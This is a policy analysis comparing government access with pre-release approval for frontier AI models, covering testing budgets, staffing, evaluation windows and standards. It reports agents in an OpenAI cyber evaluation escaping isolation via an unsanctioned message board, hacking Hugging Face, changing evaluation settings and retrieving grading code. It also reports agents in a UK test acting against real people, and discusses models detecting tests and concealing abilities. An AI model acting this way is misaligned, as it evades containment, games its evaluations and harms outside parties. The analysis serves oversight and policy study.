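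Neither the European Union nor China has tried the kind of approval that American advocates want, which would depend on tests for dangerous capabilities. China's government wants to control what its citizens read, and a company can test for that with a list of questions, train its model on the failures and test again. Testing for dangerous capabilities would cover perhaps 20 models a year instead of several hundred services, but each test would take much longer and give a less certain result. Failures would also be harder to fix without making the model less useful. A developer can fairly easily teach a chatbot to avoid a political subject, but the skill that lets a model attack a server is largely the same one that customers pay for when they ask it to find and fix flaws in their software.

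## Can governments carry out either system?

CAISI, which has done most of the US government's testing of frontier models, has a budget of about $15 million a year, enough to cover the FDA's fees for three new drug applications. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The rest comes from a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund spread over two years.

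### Staff and money

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, or about $88 million, and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which would put CAISI's staff at about 30. CAISI's $15 million budget is consistent with that number. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overhead, so the budget would pay for at most 43 of them, with nothing left for computing.

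Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that it is hard to recruit people for government, especially testers who could easily earn more at a company. But pay doesn't explain why Britain has done better, because the two offices offer nearly the same. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, or about $195,000, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*. The top of the ordinary US civil service scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. Many of UK AISI's recruits gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages.

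CAISI's political position is more likely to deter researchers who are choosing between it and a company. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. The reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings came out in June. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, questioned two White House officials about them in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026).

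Transformer also points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several flaws that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this isn't good evidence that its testers are worse.

Almost everyone who has studied the question wants CAISI to have more money. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs at least $26 million a year, and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. It reached these figures partly by comparing CAISI with UK AISI, so their closeness to UK AISI's budget doesn't confirm them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, also calls for more funding in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, along with a law to protect CAISI from political turnover.

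The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but it prepared that request before Mythos appeared. In June, the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill that would make CAISI permanent and provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that amount, and Transformer reports that a House rule capped what the bill could provide. Fees could also raise $92 million a year if developers submitted 20 frontier models annually and paid as much for each as a drug company pays for one application.

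#### The agencies in the executive order

The June executive order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge, not CAISI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on money Congress had already provided for other work. The Treasury did not specifically request fiscal 2027 funding for the new clearinghouse, and it is unclear what resources the agencies have for developing the classified tests. The NSA probably has the most hacking expertise of the three, but its budget is secret, so outsiders can't tell how many people it has assigned. CISA, which is supposed to help defend hospitals and power companies, still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic announced it.

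The Bureau of Industry and Security, which can stop a model's export, is much better funded than CAISI, which tests models. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarizes a bill that would give the bureau $414.2 million, about 15 times the request for CAISI, though most of the bureau's work has nothing to do with frontier models. When members of Congress asked who had assessed the risk before the June letter to Anthropic, the bureau's head named CAISI, S&P Global reported. The government can therefore act quickly against a model based on the judgment of an office that has had little time or money to study it.

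Britain has the opposite problem, with more testers but no power over developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI relies entirely on companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. In September, the White House asked developers to withhold their models from the institute and did not relent for 17 days. In that time, a developer could have launched a model the institute had never seen.

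A small office could manage access much more easily than approval. Testers with access can concentrate on the two or three models that worry them most. An approval office must decide on every application, give reasons that will hold up in court, and repeat the process when a developer resubmits. Approval would move some of the testing to developers, as it does with drugs, but officials would still need enough experts to judge the quality of those tests.

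### Are 21, 30, 45 or 90 days enough?

American proposals have given officials between 21 and 90 days with a model. In spring 2026, developers released about two frontier models a month, and later that year OpenAI's three main releases came 56 and 75 days apart. The table compares each proposed period with these release rates.

| Window | Where it comes from | Models under test at once | Share of the time between OpenAI's releases |
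|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | Senator Warner's July bill | 1.4 | 28 to 38 percent |
| 30 days, at most | The June executive order | 2 | 40 to 54 percent |
| 45 days | Warner's September proposal | 3 | 60 to 80 percent |
| 90 days, at most | The May draft of the order | 6 | 120 to 161 percent |

With a full 90-day window, OpenAI would have had to submit each model before releasing the previous one. The shorter windows fit between releases and cause no delay if the developer is still running its own final tests.

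With the same staff and the same flow of models, a longer window doesn't give testers more working time per model. If 30 people receive two models a month, they have 15 person-months for each, whether they keep it for 21 days or 90, because a longer window also means more models to test at once. A longer window does let them do things in sequence, such as reporting a flaw, waiting for the fix and testing again.

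Three weeks is enough to test a model if the tests already exist. SecureBio found a weak safeguard in GPT-6.2 Astra and received a corrected version within 22 days, and UK AISI's cyber test of the same model took four days. In April, UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Experiments with people are slower. A trial that compares how well novices do laboratory work with and without a model's help can take months.

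None of the four windows is long enough to build a test for a danger that nobody expected. UK AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Within three months of Zero Energy's first use, GPT-6.2 Astra was beating it every time. Zero Energy can still rank weaker models, but it no longer shows what the best ones can't do. For hacking, the Institute for Progress already looks too optimistic in assuming that tests can run for many years before they need major updates. An office that has to replace its hardest tests every few months needs permanent staff to build them, and more days with each finished model won't help.

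Defenders have a stronger case for extra time than testers do. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. A hospital with vulnerable servers then has to install the fix. Access during training would help defenders more than a longer wait between training and release.

Short windows suit access better than approval, because under approval the release is delayed if officials are late. De Mooy proposes a maximum period that must end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, a limited release, a short delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Each outcome would need written reasons tied to a published standard. An approval law could use the same list, but officials would have to be able to reach one of the five outcomes in time.

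### What it means when a model fails a hacking test

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. If it had failed all 12, its true success rate could still have been as high as about 22 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. An attacker whose model succeeded that often would have a 92 percent chance of getting in at least once in ten runs.

To bring the upper limit on the model's success rate down to 1 percent, testers would need 299 failures in a row. At $168 a run, the median cost of a success for GPT-6.2 Astra, the runs would cost about $50,000, which even CAISI could afford. But the results would apply only to one network, one way of instructing the model and one spending limit.

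The spending limit matters because a model that fails with $100 of computing may succeed with $10,000. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests can make a model look less capable than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A foreign intelligence service can always afford to spend more than the testers did. Testers can stop once a model succeeds, but if it keeps failing, they have to keep paying to find out whether a larger budget would change the result.

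Testing also takes skill, because a model's performance depends increasingly on its scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions that testers build around it. The Institute for Progress explains that testers have to experiment to find the best setup, then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning. They may discover that the model succeeded by trying every possible answer, or that it failed because a question was faulty. Experts who can do this work are scarce, and an understaffed office will do less of it and be more likely to report that a model is harmless.

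#### Models that recognize a test

A model might also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In 2025, testers sometimes received responses from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that identified the exchange as a likely test. UK AISI now studies whether models detect tests and change their behavior.

In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI reported that five agents also got into its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A score is hard to trust if the model can change the test's settings. An agent that works out how it will be graded could also, in principle, decide to do badly, but these agents were trying to score well, so the case is not evidence that models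 hide their abilities.

Concealed abilities are a bigger problem for model approval than for access. If a model conceals a dangerous ability, testers miss it under either system and the model reaches the public. Under approval, the developer also gets an official decision that the model is safe, and hospitals may take fewer precautions as a result. Testers can reduce the risk by briefly training the model on the task to see whether a hidden ability appears, or by examining its internal workings for signs that it detected the test. Both methods require deeper access than customers get. Monitoring after release would catch some of what these methods miss.

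### Has anyone written a standard for "safe enough"?

Officials who only have access to a model don't need a standard for judging whether it is safe. They can report that it broke into a certain kind of server in 12 out of 12 attempts, and leave the developer, the server's maker and the hospitals to decide what to do. To order a stop, officials need a definition of danger, though a single alarming result can meet it. To approve a model, they must judge its remaining risk acceptable, which requires knowing how large that risk is.

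Aircraft rules require any failure that would destroy the plane to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. They can calculate such a figure because they know how often each part fails and how the parts depend on each other. But nobody can break a frontier model down into parts with known failure rates.

The simplest standard would be that testers can't get past the model's safeguards, but no current model would pass. By May 2026 UK AISI had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested, and its team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A workable standard would have to accept that safeguards sometimes fail, then specify how skilled the attacker is, how much time and computing power the attacker may use, and how much help from the model is too much. Developers and officials could argue about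 each of these for years.

Governments could instead ask only whether a model is more dangerous than those already on the market. Anthropic argued this way in June, when it showed that eight other models could write the same exploit as Fable. The comparison is practical because testers can run the same task on old and new models, but it allows the accepted level of danger to rise over time. If each release could be 10 percent more capable than the last, the permitted level would nearly double after seven releases. A model with an ability that no earlier model had would fail, however good its safeguards were, unless the comparison took them into account.

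No government is known to have published a standard of this kind for hacking or biological weapons. The threshold in the June executive order determines only which models officials want to see. The House's FRONTIER Act describes a danger serious enough to justify stopping a model, but a model that poses less danger than that is not necessarily safe. The European Union's Code of Practice asks each developer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and defend them. China has exact pass rates, but they apply to what chatbots say.

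Britain may be the first to finish a technical standard. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI in October, partly to develop such standards. Until a standard is finished, an approval office would have to decide case by case what it could tolerate. Officials treated Fable and GPT-5.6 this way, and even people who favored government control objected.

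### Dangers that arise before a release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee to the British AI minister, describes how the agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

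The damage occurred during testing, so neither access just before a release nor a ban on release without approval would have prevented it.

Governments could extend access to this stage more easily than licensing, by having evaluators work inside the company all year. In theory, a license for the developer could do more than access alone, because it could set rules for isolating dangerous tests, and officials could suspend it if the company broke them. The FRONTIER Act would do some of this without such a license, because its verifiers and stop orders would also cover internal models.

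In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the British government is considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and whether its planned cybersecurity law should do more to protect hospitals and utilities against AI systems that escape human control. UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are also working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. At the same time, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Withholding release would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July.

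Access and approval can both add to this danger because they require more tests of hacking ability. In August, agents in one of the British institute's own tests acted against real people. A law that requires more testing should therefore also specify how testers must contain the models. Approval would probably need stricter containment rules than voluntary access, since developers would run more and harder tests to get it.

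### Open-weight and foreign models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so requiring approval before release is the stronger system for American open-weight models, provided that the tests are good enough. Government access helps only if the developer acts on what the government finds. Mandatory access combined with a short freeze on release would cover the worst cases and delay other models less than required approval would.

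Neither system does much about model weights published by Chinese developers such as Moonshot or DeepSeek. Congress could ban American companies from hosting these models, but criminals would ignore the ban.

The AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their hacking abilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months, so it may no longer be closing. If it stays between four and seven months, a model that is as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra but lacks OpenAI's safeguards will become available for anyone to download between March and June 2027.

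Refusing to approve GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore have given defenders only those few months, without one of the best tools for finding flaws in their own systems. Giving defenders early access makes better use of the same period. British officials have tried this in two pilot projects, in which frontier models helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. The October budget package added £70 million for a center that will use AI to look for flaws in critical infrastructure.

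Once a foreign developer publishes an open-weight model, testers can download the weights and examine them as closely as they like, without a contract or anyone's cooperation. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and UK AISI came too late to affect the release, but hospitals and banks could still use it to prepare.

### When does an update become a new model?

Changes after training can make a model more dangerous, so officials need to test updates as well as new models. This is easier under an access system than under licensing, because a developer can let officials with standing access run the usual tests on each version, and nobody has to decide whether that version counts as a new model.

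Under model approval, deciding whether a release is a new model or an update has legal consequences, because an unapproved new model is illegal and an update to an approved one may not be. Developers would try to present large improvements as updates, and cautious regulators would try to treat small updates as new models.

De Mooy proposes combining a published screen with tests for dangerous abilities, checks for significant changes after training, and consideration of how widely the developer distributes the model. This is sensible, but it means more work for the same 30 people. For an approval system, the most practical remedy is the one the FDA uses for medical AI, where officials approve a plan for later changes in advance.

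Testing each model version separately can miss some dangers. De Mooy argues that important abilities increasingly come from systems in which several models share information and use tools together. For example, the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents and began on a message board, so a test of one agent working alone could easily have missed the danger. De Mooy would have officials assess the whole system, including the tools and data its agents can reach, and hold whoever assembles it responsible. That will often be a customer rather than the developer, so an approval rule would have to cover thousands of businesses. Officials with access could instead test a few typical systems and publish a warning.

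### Protecting the models that officials hold

A government that collects unreleased models becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal one. In 2020 Russian intelligence got into networks at the Treasury and Commerce departments, which both have roles in the June executive order. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools. North Korean hackers used one in the WannaCry attack, which forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Stolen weights could do more damage than a single hacking tool, because thieves could remove the safeguards and use the model to find new software flaws.

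The risk of theft depends on what officials hold, not on whether they can veto a release. Warner's bill requires only access, but it would send every covered model's weights to the NSA, creating a richer target than an approval system whose testers worked on the developers' own servers. Still, an official who can refuse permission can more easily demand the weights, and a developer in a hurry will find it hard to say no. Information about a model's design and training data would also be valuable to a thief, and the Congressional Research Service says companies may face more probing questions about both even under the voluntary scheme.

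The simplest remedy is for officials to test the model on the developer's machines, with the logging turned off as European rules allow, and keep no copy. Secret tests, such as those about nuclear weapons, are harder to run this way. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum that directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help companies secure their data centers. If a developer's data center were secure enough for secret work, the government would have less reason to ask for the model's weights.
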